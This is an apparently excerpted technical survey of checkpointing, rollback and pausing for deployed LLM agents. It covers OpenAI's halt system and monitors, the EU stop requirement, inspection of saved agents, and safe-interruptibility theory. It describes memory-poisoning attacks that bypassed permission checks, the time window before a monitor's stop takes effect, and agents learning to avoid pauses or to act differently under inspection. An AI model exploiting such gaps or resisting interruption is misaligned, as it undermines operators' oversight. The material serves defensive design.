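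The restoration returns the workspace to its state before the approval but leaves the log unchanged. When the restored branch reaches the approval step, the runtime identifies it as the same action and reuses the existing approval, so the school is not asked twice. A payment to L is a different action. It would make the sequence budget, approval, payment to R, payment to L, which the policy does not allow. If the restored branch must still be able to buy from L, it has no safe way to continue, so the checker rejects the restoration before the agent contacts L.

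### Two safe plans that conflict

A harder problem arises when a task must keep two plans available, each safe by itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a software release. The normal plan is to get approval and then deploy, and the emergency plan is to deploy and then file a report. The policy permits both plans but forbids deploying first and getting approval afterwards.

Both plans include deployment, and no set of rules keeps both plans available. If the runtime lets the agent deploy first, the normal plan can no longer finish legally, but if it forbids deploying first, the emergency plan cannot start.

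The checker finds conflicts like this by elimination. It lists every complete order of steps that the policy allows, then examines each point along each order. If some outcome is still possible at that point but has no permitted way to finish, the checker removes the order. Removing one order can leave another outcome with no permitted way to finish, so the checker repeats the process until a pass removes nothing.

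| Round | Orders on the list | Order removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve then deploy; deploy then report | Deploy then report | After deploying, the normal plan could finish only with a late approval |
| 2 | Approve then deploy | Approve then deploy | The emergency plan now has no way to finish |
| 3 | None | None | The checker rejects the request |

If the list is empty, the removals and their reasons prove that no safe rules exist, and another program can verify the proof. If some orders remain, they include every safe way to continue, so the checker blocks nothing unnecessarily. The company could resolve the release conflict by choosing a plan at the start or by allowing approval after an emergency deployment.

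### What the proofs cover

Zheng and colleagues checked the central part of their method in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. For workflows with a finite number of steps in a fixed order, the Lean proofs establish that the checker accepts a request exactly when a safe way to continue exists. They cover two forms each of forking, restoring and merging, and show that the guarantee still holds after any finite series of later calls. The extension to steps that can happen in more than one order, and the claim that the complete runtime behaves like an ideal one that applies each change in a single instant, have written proofs that were not checked in Lean.

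The proofs depend on conditions that a company has to meet.

- Developers must register the workflow beforehand, including its possible tool calls, their order, the outcomes that count as finished, and which calls refer to the same action.
- Every tool call must go through the runtime, and the runtime's own updates must either happen completely or not at all.
- Outside services must either recognise repeated requests or answer questions about earlier ones, and must supply signed records of completed actions.

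Registration suits purchasing and software releases, which usually follow set procedures. It works much less well for an agent that invents its own procedure, because the runtime rejects any call that doesn't match a registered template.

A proof by Zheng and colleagues supports the demand for registration. They showed that if a record contains every call and every authorisation but not the links between them, no checker can always give the right answer. After a restoration, for example, a request to "approve purchase 42" could be a repeat or a new request with the same wording. The comparing model proposed in *ACRFence* will therefore sometimes have to guess if it has only the wording and arguments of two calls. However, it needs no registration, so a company could use it with an agent whose tasks nobody has mapped out.

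The checker is fast for small workflows. It took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to accept requests with 2 to 128 possible outcomes. Steps that can happen in any order slow it down because it lists every order. Six such steps have 720 possible orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to list. Ten such steps have more than 3.6 million.

In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, Nakajima (2026) checked how far ordinary logs support restoration. He or she examined all 317,296 points at which the runs recorded in 5,540 public logs could have been stopped. The log was enough to rebuild the agent's recorded state at every point. But 11 per cent of the points fell between a request to a model and its answer, so the agent could not safely continue. At another 38 per cent, it could continue only if the runtime supplied the recorded answer instead of asking the model again.

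The audit also covered 121 actual forks, and the copied events matched the originals in every one. None of these forks had crossed an external effect, so the audit did not test forks made after an agent has sent a payment.

### Undoing changes in a remote database

The methods so far stop an agent from repeating or combining actions wrongly. PLANARIAN (Guo and colleagues, September 2026) instead reverses remote changes when it rolls back the sandbox.

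The agent's requests to a remote database pass through a proxy, a program that can alter them on the way. When the agent requests a change to rows, the proxy turns the request into three operations that succeed or fail together: saving the old values, making the change, and recording which rows it affected. If somebody later rolls the agent back, the proxy reverses the changes, starting with the most recent, and PLANARIAN then restores the files and running programs.

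If the payment agent changes an invoice's status from "open" to "paid" and adds a row to the ledger, a rollback deletes that row and sets the invoice back to "open". PLANARIAN keeps the local and remote parts consistent by waiting for current tool calls to finish before each save and holding new ones until the save is complete, much as TSO quiesced a job before copying it.

The proxy blocks any request it has no method for undoing. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for database commands, so it cannot reverse a bank payment. Someone would have to write reversing actions for each new service, and some actions have none. For example, a company can ask a supplier to return money, but the supplier may refuse.

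Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. If someone else marks the invoice "disputed" after the agent has marked it "paid", restoring the old value would set it to "open" and erase that person's change. IBM's checkpoint/restart similarly deleted directory entries that other jobs had added.

Forks are more restricted because two branches of an agent can have separate copies of their files but would still change the same remote database. PLANARIAN therefore cuts the new branch off from the database unless the database can create a separate branch of itself, as products such as Dolt and Neon can.

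### Telling the agent about the rollback

PLANARIAN rolls back everything except the conversation, which would then still refer to files and database rows that no longer exist. Unlike a TSO job returning from a swap, the agent needs information about which parts of its history still apply. PLANARIAN therefore gives the harness a notice to add to the conversation. The notice reports the rollback, describes the restored state, and lists the results of earlier attempts from the same point. An agent that has failed to repair a server one way can then try another.

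Guo and colleagues tested both the benefits of going back and the cost of saving so often.

| Test | Result with PLANARIAN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mario, 100 steps | 15 times the score | An agent that could not go back |
| Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, 100 steps | 1.4 times the score in each | An agent that could not go back |
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% more time | 20% more with complete snapshots |
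| 16 software-building tasks | Less than 3% more time | 59% more with complete snapshots |
| 50 database tasks, restoring files and database together | 3% more time | No saving at all |

The game results slightly overstate the value of rollback, because taking snapshots changed the timing of the games, and an agent that took snapshots but could not go back also scored higher than one that could do neither. The tests also do not separate the effect of the notice from that of the rollback. This matters because Liu, Fang and Qian found that agents often failed to act properly on a short alert that a file had changed. The overhead figures, which come from replayed tool calls, show that overhead is low enough to save frequently, but they do not measure how often PLANARIAN would prevent a harmful restoration.

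### A record that restoration never rewinds

These methods all keep a record outside the agent and leave that record unchanged when they restore the agent. The record may contain payments, current permissions or the old values of database rows. The restored agent's state doesn't include the actions it took after the save, so the software around it has to record them, as Khan's REMIT package and durable execution engines also do. *L3M* (2026), a runtime from October, builds the conversation itself from a lasting log, so resuming, rewinding and forking all use the same mechanism.

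The record protects the agent only if it is stored outside every checkpoint that somebody might restore. If a developer keeps the payment log in the agent's sandbox, restoring a snapshot of the sandbox also restores the old log. The same happens if the log is in a database with other company data and an administrator restores that database from last night's backup. The log is then missing this morning's payments, even though the bank has already made them.

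The methods ask very different things of outside services.

| Method | What the outside record contains | What outside services have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Irreversible calls and their replies | Nothing extra for payments; a list of used approvals for single-use approvals |
| DART | Which finished work used which output | Nothing, because developers decide which effects a rollback may cross |
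| Cordon | Waiting and released requests | A way to recognise repeats, or evidence of whether a request succeeded |
| Agent libOS | Current permissions, intended actions and outcomes | A way to look up receipts, if recovery is to be automatic |
| Exact checker | Workflow steps and authorisations | Recognition of repeats or answers to queries, and signed completion records |
| PLANARIAN | Old values of changed data | Operations that reverse each change, and separate branches for forks |

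Methods that need little support from the bank are of limited use when a connection breaks after the agent sends a payment but before the bank replies. Unless the bank can supply evidence of whether the payment went through, Cordon and Agent libOS stop and leave a person to look for it on the account statement. This is slow, but it may be the only safe choice on Monday if the bank has already deleted the idempotency key for a payment sent on Friday. A company can avoid much of this work by choosing a payment service that lets it look up old payments by invoice number, since that number stays the same however the agent words its request.

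## Pausing deployed agents to inspect and govern them

Companies also pause agents to inspect them or to stop them from doing harm. TSO swapped a job out when it was waiting or its turn was over, and brought it back automatically. An agent under suspicion is often busy when it is told to stop. It also has to stay paused, even if a reply it was waiting for arrives, until someone has examined its saved state and decided that it may continue.

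### Halting at once or letting work finish

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system, introduced nine days earlier in OpenAI's *Control Room*, covers the company's research jobs, such as training and testing agents. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how a stop works and says that OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

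1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To pause the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests model output, the server checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers keep temporary copies of the permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again.

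In the measurements of coding agents described earlier, a tool call averaged 0.9 seconds and the model typically took 1.8 to 3.7 seconds to respond. At that pace, an agent could complete roughly 8 to 13 more turns in the 35 seconds before the stop took effect. Refusing model output also does not by itself stop a command already running in the sandbox or cancel a request already sent to a bank.

Suppose the payment agent is told to stop on Monday morning. An immediate halt, which cuts off everything at once, would leave different work unfinished than a quiesced pause would.

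| What is under way | After an immediate halt | After a quiesced pause |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing a tool request | The request breaks off and has no effect | The harness stores the complete request without carrying it out |
| The bank has the payment instruction but has not replied | Nobody in the company knows whether the payment went through | The harness records the receipt |
| A program is writing to the ledger | The ledger may contain half an entry | The entry is complete |
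| The agent has paid but not started the ledger entry | The entry is missing | The entry is still missing |

The last row shows that quiescing completes operations but not necessarily the task. An operator who wants the books to balance during the pause must either let the agent take another step or make the entry by hand.

Quiescing also gives a harmful operation time to finish. If the agent is deleting customer records, an operator should kill the command, even though this may leave the database inconsistent. The operator can safely wait for the bank's reply, because the payment has already been sent and the reply only adds information. It is therefore sensible to refuse all new model output and tool calls immediately, then decide separately about each operation still running. The harness can kill any operation that runs past a deadline and mark its outcome as unknown.

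### The European stop requirement

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, will require providers of high-risk systems to let the people assigned to oversight interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

The article does not define a safe state. Cutting off the model's output would probably not be enough if the agent left a payment unrecorded or a machine running, so the wording fits a quiesced pause better than an immediate halt. But a system that kept doing damage for an hour while it quiesced would hardly meet the requirement. For each kind of task, a provider would have to work out which unfinished operations are safe to abandon.

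The requirement is not yet in force. *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley says the EU postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready. Cooley adds that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, providers can keep selling it without meeting the new obligations unless they change its design significantly.

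These rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that pays suppliers' invoices. US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

### What an inspector can read

A saved agent leaves an inspector plenty to examine, but each part has limits.

| Part of the saved agent | What it can show | What it can miss |
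|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool requests and results | Earlier text that the harness has replaced with a summary |
| Files | What the agent produced or changed | Who or what prompted each change |
| Stored memory | Notes that will influence later tasks | Where a note came from |
| Process memory | Data that running programs have not written to disk | Its meaning, unless the inspector has suitable tools |
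| Pending calls | What the agent was about to do | What it would have done next |

The pending call is the most useful place to start with the payment agent, because the inspector can compare the account number in it with the supplier's verified details. Process memory needs more care because it may contain passwords and other people's personal data. Anyone who can read a snapshot may therefore gain more access than the agent had.

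An inspector may be unable to read the model's reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI added an option that returns reasoning to developers in encrypted form. Developers can store it and send it back with the next request, but only OpenAI can decrypt it. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, also released in 2025, return a readable summary along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A company investigating its own agent may therefore have the complete record and still need the provider's help to read it. If the provider has kept no copy, it will in turn need the company's encrypted copy.

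Readable reasoning is not conclusive either. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they want the harness to write the records inspectors rely on. Ordinary logs often lack the details inspectors need. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and general rules flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

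Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that records every transfer of information between the agent's context, history, memory and surroundings. Each record lists the sources of the information, how far to trust them, and which approval covers an action. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous record, so that later tampering can be detected. They tested the system on 240 runs, half with a planted fault. In the faulty runs, the step that caused the fault could be identified from the full records 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent from a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between each piece of information and its sources lowered the full system's score to 48.3 per cent. Because they chose the faults to match the transfers that their system records, the test is better evidence of what information an inspector needs than of how often the system would succeed in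 ordinary use.

An inspector can also copy the saved agent into an isolated sandbox, replace the bank with a simulated one and see what the agent does next. One harmless run is weak evidence of safety, because the model may act differently each time. If the agent would make a harmful payment in 10 per cent of continuations, the chance that 20 independent copies would all avoid one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The simulated bank also has to respond like the real one, or the copies may behave in ways that the original would not.

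### A faithful copy of a compromised agent

If an attacker has influenced an agent, restoring the agent's exact state also restores that influence. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page and saved the instructions hidden there to its memory. The agent later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed its permission checks. Pausing this agent would not have removed the instructions, and a checkpoint would have preserved them.

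Memory can become dangerous even without an attacker. Many systems merge old notes to save space, and the merged note may keep a claim but lose the limits on its use. The payment agent might store "an unverified email gives a new account for this supplier", which a merge could shorten to "the supplier has a new account", which sounds like an established fact. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse and report that it occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

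Summaries of long conversations cause a related problem because they can drop the user's constraints. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summarising programs kept on average only 17 per cent of them. If the saved context contains no rule against paying foreign accounts, an inspector therefore has to check the full transcript, because the manager may have stated a rule that the harness dropped.

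Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the attack helps only if someone knows when the attack happened and the checkpoint includes the agent's memory. LangGraph keeps shared notes outside its checkpoints, so a rollback would leave a poisoned note in place. The inspector needs to trace the note to its source and find everything else that came from that source, including notes that other agents have copied.

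### Editing an agent before it resumes

Once the inspector has found a false account number, the company can correct the saved state instead of abandoning the task. But the agent may have already written the number into the payment file, quoted it to the manager and used it to reject an earlier invoice. Correcting it in only one place would then leave the saved history inconsistent.

Adding a correction leaves an attacker's text in the context, where it can still affect the model. If the operator deletes the text instead, later messages may refer to something no longer there, and the operator also has to clear any leftover cache on the model's server. Deleting the text and rebuilding the cache is safer for malicious instructions, but a dated correction followed by a fresh lookup keeps more of the useful history when the error was an honest mistake.

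Anthropic requires developers to return reasoning blocks unchanged during tool use, which also limits what an inspector can edit. If a block is encrypted, the inspector cannot tell whether it repeats the false number. It may be simpler to start a new conversation with a checked account of the finished work, the payments already made and the user's constraints. Somebody should copy the constraints from the original messages, because automatic summaries lose so many of them.

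The company should make any changes on a copy, keep the original as evidence, and record who changed what. Guo and colleagues keep PLANARIAN's notes on earlier attempts separate from the saved state, and an inspector could add findings the same way, without altering the snapshot.

An approval given before the edit may no longer apply. If the manager approved a payment to the false account, correcting the account number makes it a different payment, and the manager has to approve it again.

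### Old credentials and new models

A credential that lets an agent use a bank's service may expire within hours. If it expires during a pause, the restored agent's first request fails, and the agent may mistake this for a technical fault and look for another way to pay. The harness should renew the credential before the agent resumes. Renewal is also a convenient time to decide whether the agent should still have access, much as IBM's operators had to re-enter passwords for protected files.

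When an agent is paused for investigation, the operator should revoke its credentials immediately rather than wait for them to expire, because a snapshot may contain working credentials that a fork could use. If the agent resumes, the operator should issue narrower ones. Keeping permissions outside the checkpoint, as Agent libOS does, means that restoring the checkpoint doesn't restore the old permissions.

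New credentials can also cause problems. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that resumes after a crash can act on one approval several times, each time with a newly issued single-use credential. Each credential is valid and unused, so it passes the bank's check. The service that issues the credentials can prevent this by counting how often the agent has acted on the approval.

The provider may also retire the model during a long investigation. The company could then no longer run the saved agent to reproduce the fault, and any tests of what the agent would do next would apply only to the old model. The company should run its test copies on the old model while it is available, to understand the fault, and again on the new model before resuming the agent.

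The same caution applies to a new harness. Shah and Kathrotia cite results in which changing the harness around one model changed its success on coding tasks by more than the gap between the top 30 entries on a public ranking. The ranking does not establish that the harness was the cause, but the difference is large enough to treat the model and harness as a pair. Approval to resume the payment agent should therefore name the versions of both.

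### Who decides that an agent may continue

When an agent stops for an ordinary approval, the manager's answer also restarts it. After a halt order, answering the request and restarting the agent should be separate decisions, because the manager knows whether the company owes €18,400 but may not know whether somebody has tampered with the agent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of an agent's session. If the agent seems to be bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue after a false alarm. Leaving the decision to the user makes sense when the constraint protects the user, but it is a weaker safeguard when the boundary protects somebody else, because the user may want the task finished regardless.

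Frequent false alarms make the decision harder. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor pauses 90 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it pauses 90 harmful and 999 harmless sessions. A user who has seen ten harmless pauses may approve the next one without reading it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

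Someone other than the user has to impose more serious pauses. When OpenAI observed unexpected failures in a long-running model it was using internally, it paused access to the model. It restored limited access only after building new tests, improving the model's training and adding the monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

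A company could let users clear minor alerts on deployed agents, but require a written finding from someone who did not run the task before resuming an agent paused over possible tampering. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A two-person rule could also suit resuming an agent that controls large payments.

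### One paused agent among three

Pausing becomes harder when agents depend on one another. Suppose the accounts department divides the payment work among three of them:

- The intake agent checks invoices and sends instructions to the payment agent.
- The payment agent locks an invoice's record, pays the invoice and sends the receipt to the ledger agent.
- The ledger agent locks the supplier's page in the ledger, waits for the receipt and makes the entry.

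A lock prevents anyone else from changing a record until its holder releases it. At 10:00 an operator pauses the payment agent for a two-hour inspection, just after the agent has paid an invoice but before it has sent the receipt.

If the other two agents keep running, the ledger agent waits for the receipt and keeps the supplier's page locked. The intake agent cannot correct the locked invoice, but it keeps processing others and sends an instruction every two minutes. By noon, 60 instructions up to two hours old are waiting, and the payment agent would then start paying from them.

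Many systems make locks expire so that a crashed program cannot block everyone else. If the locks last ten minutes, the intake agent can lock the invoice at 10:10. It finds no receipt, concludes that the payment failed and asks a backup program to pay. The supplier has now been paid twice. At noon the payment agent resumes with a context in which it still holds the lock, and may overwrite the intake agent's changes.

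Numbering the locks prevents this overwriting. If the payment agent's lock was number 41 and the intake agent's is 42, the database can reject any later write that carries 41. This protects the record but does not reverse the second payment.

Pausing all three agents avoids the duplicate, as long as the backup program also waits. The operator also has to save the messages in transit, so that the saved states form a consistent cut. The ledger agent will never finish its current step, because it is waiting for a receipt that the paused payment agent will not send. To quiesce the agents, the operator therefore has to count an agent that is only waiting for a message as already quiet.

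| | Pause the payment agent alone | Pause all three |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | Another agent may change it once the lock expires | The other agents leave it alone |
| New instructions | 60 accumulate | None |
| The missing receipt | Other agents may take it as a failed payment | Nobody acts on its absence |
| False information already sent | Other agents may use it | The inspector can find it first |
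| Delay | Only work that needs the payment agent | All the department's invoices |

The database keeps running even when all three agents stop, so their locks may expire. Before resuming them, the harness has to check which locks they still hold and reacquire the others.

Pausing a single agent works best if the harness first lets it send its receipts and release its locks, and tells the other agents not to expect replies. If the operator suspects an attack and doesn't want the agent to send anything more, the harness can pass on the bank's receipt itself and hold the agent's other messages for inspection. If the agent has sent anything since the trouble began, the operator should also pause the agents that received it. The operator could identify them from the records that Shah and Kathrotia propose, so a company with 50 agents would not have to pause them all.

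### Telling an agent how long it was away

TSO's rule that a job must not detect that it was halted still suits many programs inside an agent's sandbox, but not the model, which has to check after a pause whether the facts in its context are still true.

A pause is also hard to hide from the agent, which can read the clock or notice the timestamps on new bank records. If the operator pauses it for two hours during a database search, the search may appear to have taken that long. If the agent does not know about the pause, it might reasonably conclude that the database is faulty and start looking for another source.

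There are arguments for telling the agent less. An agent that learns somebody suspected it of overpaying might start refusing legitimate invoices, or behave unusually carefully for a while, which would make further inspection less informative. These risks come mainly from stating the reason for the pause, so a notice can omit it and give only how long the pause lasted and what changed in practice: "You were paused from 10:00 to 12:00. Your bank access has changed. Look up the supplier's account again before paying."

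Since agents often fail to act on short alerts, the harness should also block the payment until the agent has made a new lookup.

### Whether interruptions change what an agent learns

An agent that is still learning might learn to avoid being paused. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong examined this risk in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. They wanted agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

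In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's usual way of choosing actions with one the operator has chosen. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal with no further interruptions. The agent still obeys each interruption, but the interruption must not affect what it learns.

Suppose an agent earns 6 points for handling a domestic invoice. A foreign invoice is worth 10 points if the agent pays it and nothing if it sets the invoice aside. An operator interrupts half of the foreign cases and makes the agent set them aside. Two standard learning methods value the choice of a foreign invoice differently:

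- Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, max(10, 0) = 10. The agent continues to prefer foreign invoices.
- Sarsa uses the action actually taken at the next step, which averages (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. The agent learns to prefer domestic invoices, because nobody interrupts those.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change, which is to use the action the agent would have chosen without the operator. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring enough, so the operator cannot interrupt it constantly at first.

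*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the theory to several agents, which is harder because interrupting one agent changes what the others experience. Agents that learn independently can still be safely interrupted if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their learning. This is another argument against hiding a pause, at least from the software that trains the agent.

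Language-model agents do not usually change their weights during a task, so pausing the payment agent on Monday does not directly train its model. The pause can still affect a new model if the company trains it on Monday's log. Developers often train such models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected and less likely when they earn less. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple safety tests for learning agents, classes these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible unless they are modified. If the trainer scores every paused task as a failure, the model may learn to avoid whatever led to a pause, including openly reporting a problem.

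In his 2017 encyclopedia entry *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky summarises the remedy as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In a policy-gradient method, the update is proportional to R − b, the reward minus the expected reward. Setting R equal to b makes the update zero, so the agent learns nothing from the interruption.

As a result, the agent also learns nothing from a justified pause. If the operator stopped it because it was about to pay a fraudster, the developer probably wants to discourage that payment. The trainer can do so by penalising the attempted payment, whether or not anybody interrupted it. The agent's stored memory needs a similar check, since a note such as "large foreign payments get stopped" could change its behaviour without any training.

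*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button of earlier theory with shutdown requests made in particular circumstances. It also drops the requirement that agents must not cause such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. By the same reasoning, a payment agent that finds signs of tampering in its own memory should ask for a pause.

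*ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to test how agents respond to a shutdown request by inserting one at different points in recorded runs of ordinary tasks. A company could do the same with its own logs, for instance by asking the payment agent to stop after it has paid an invoice but before it has made the ledger entry.
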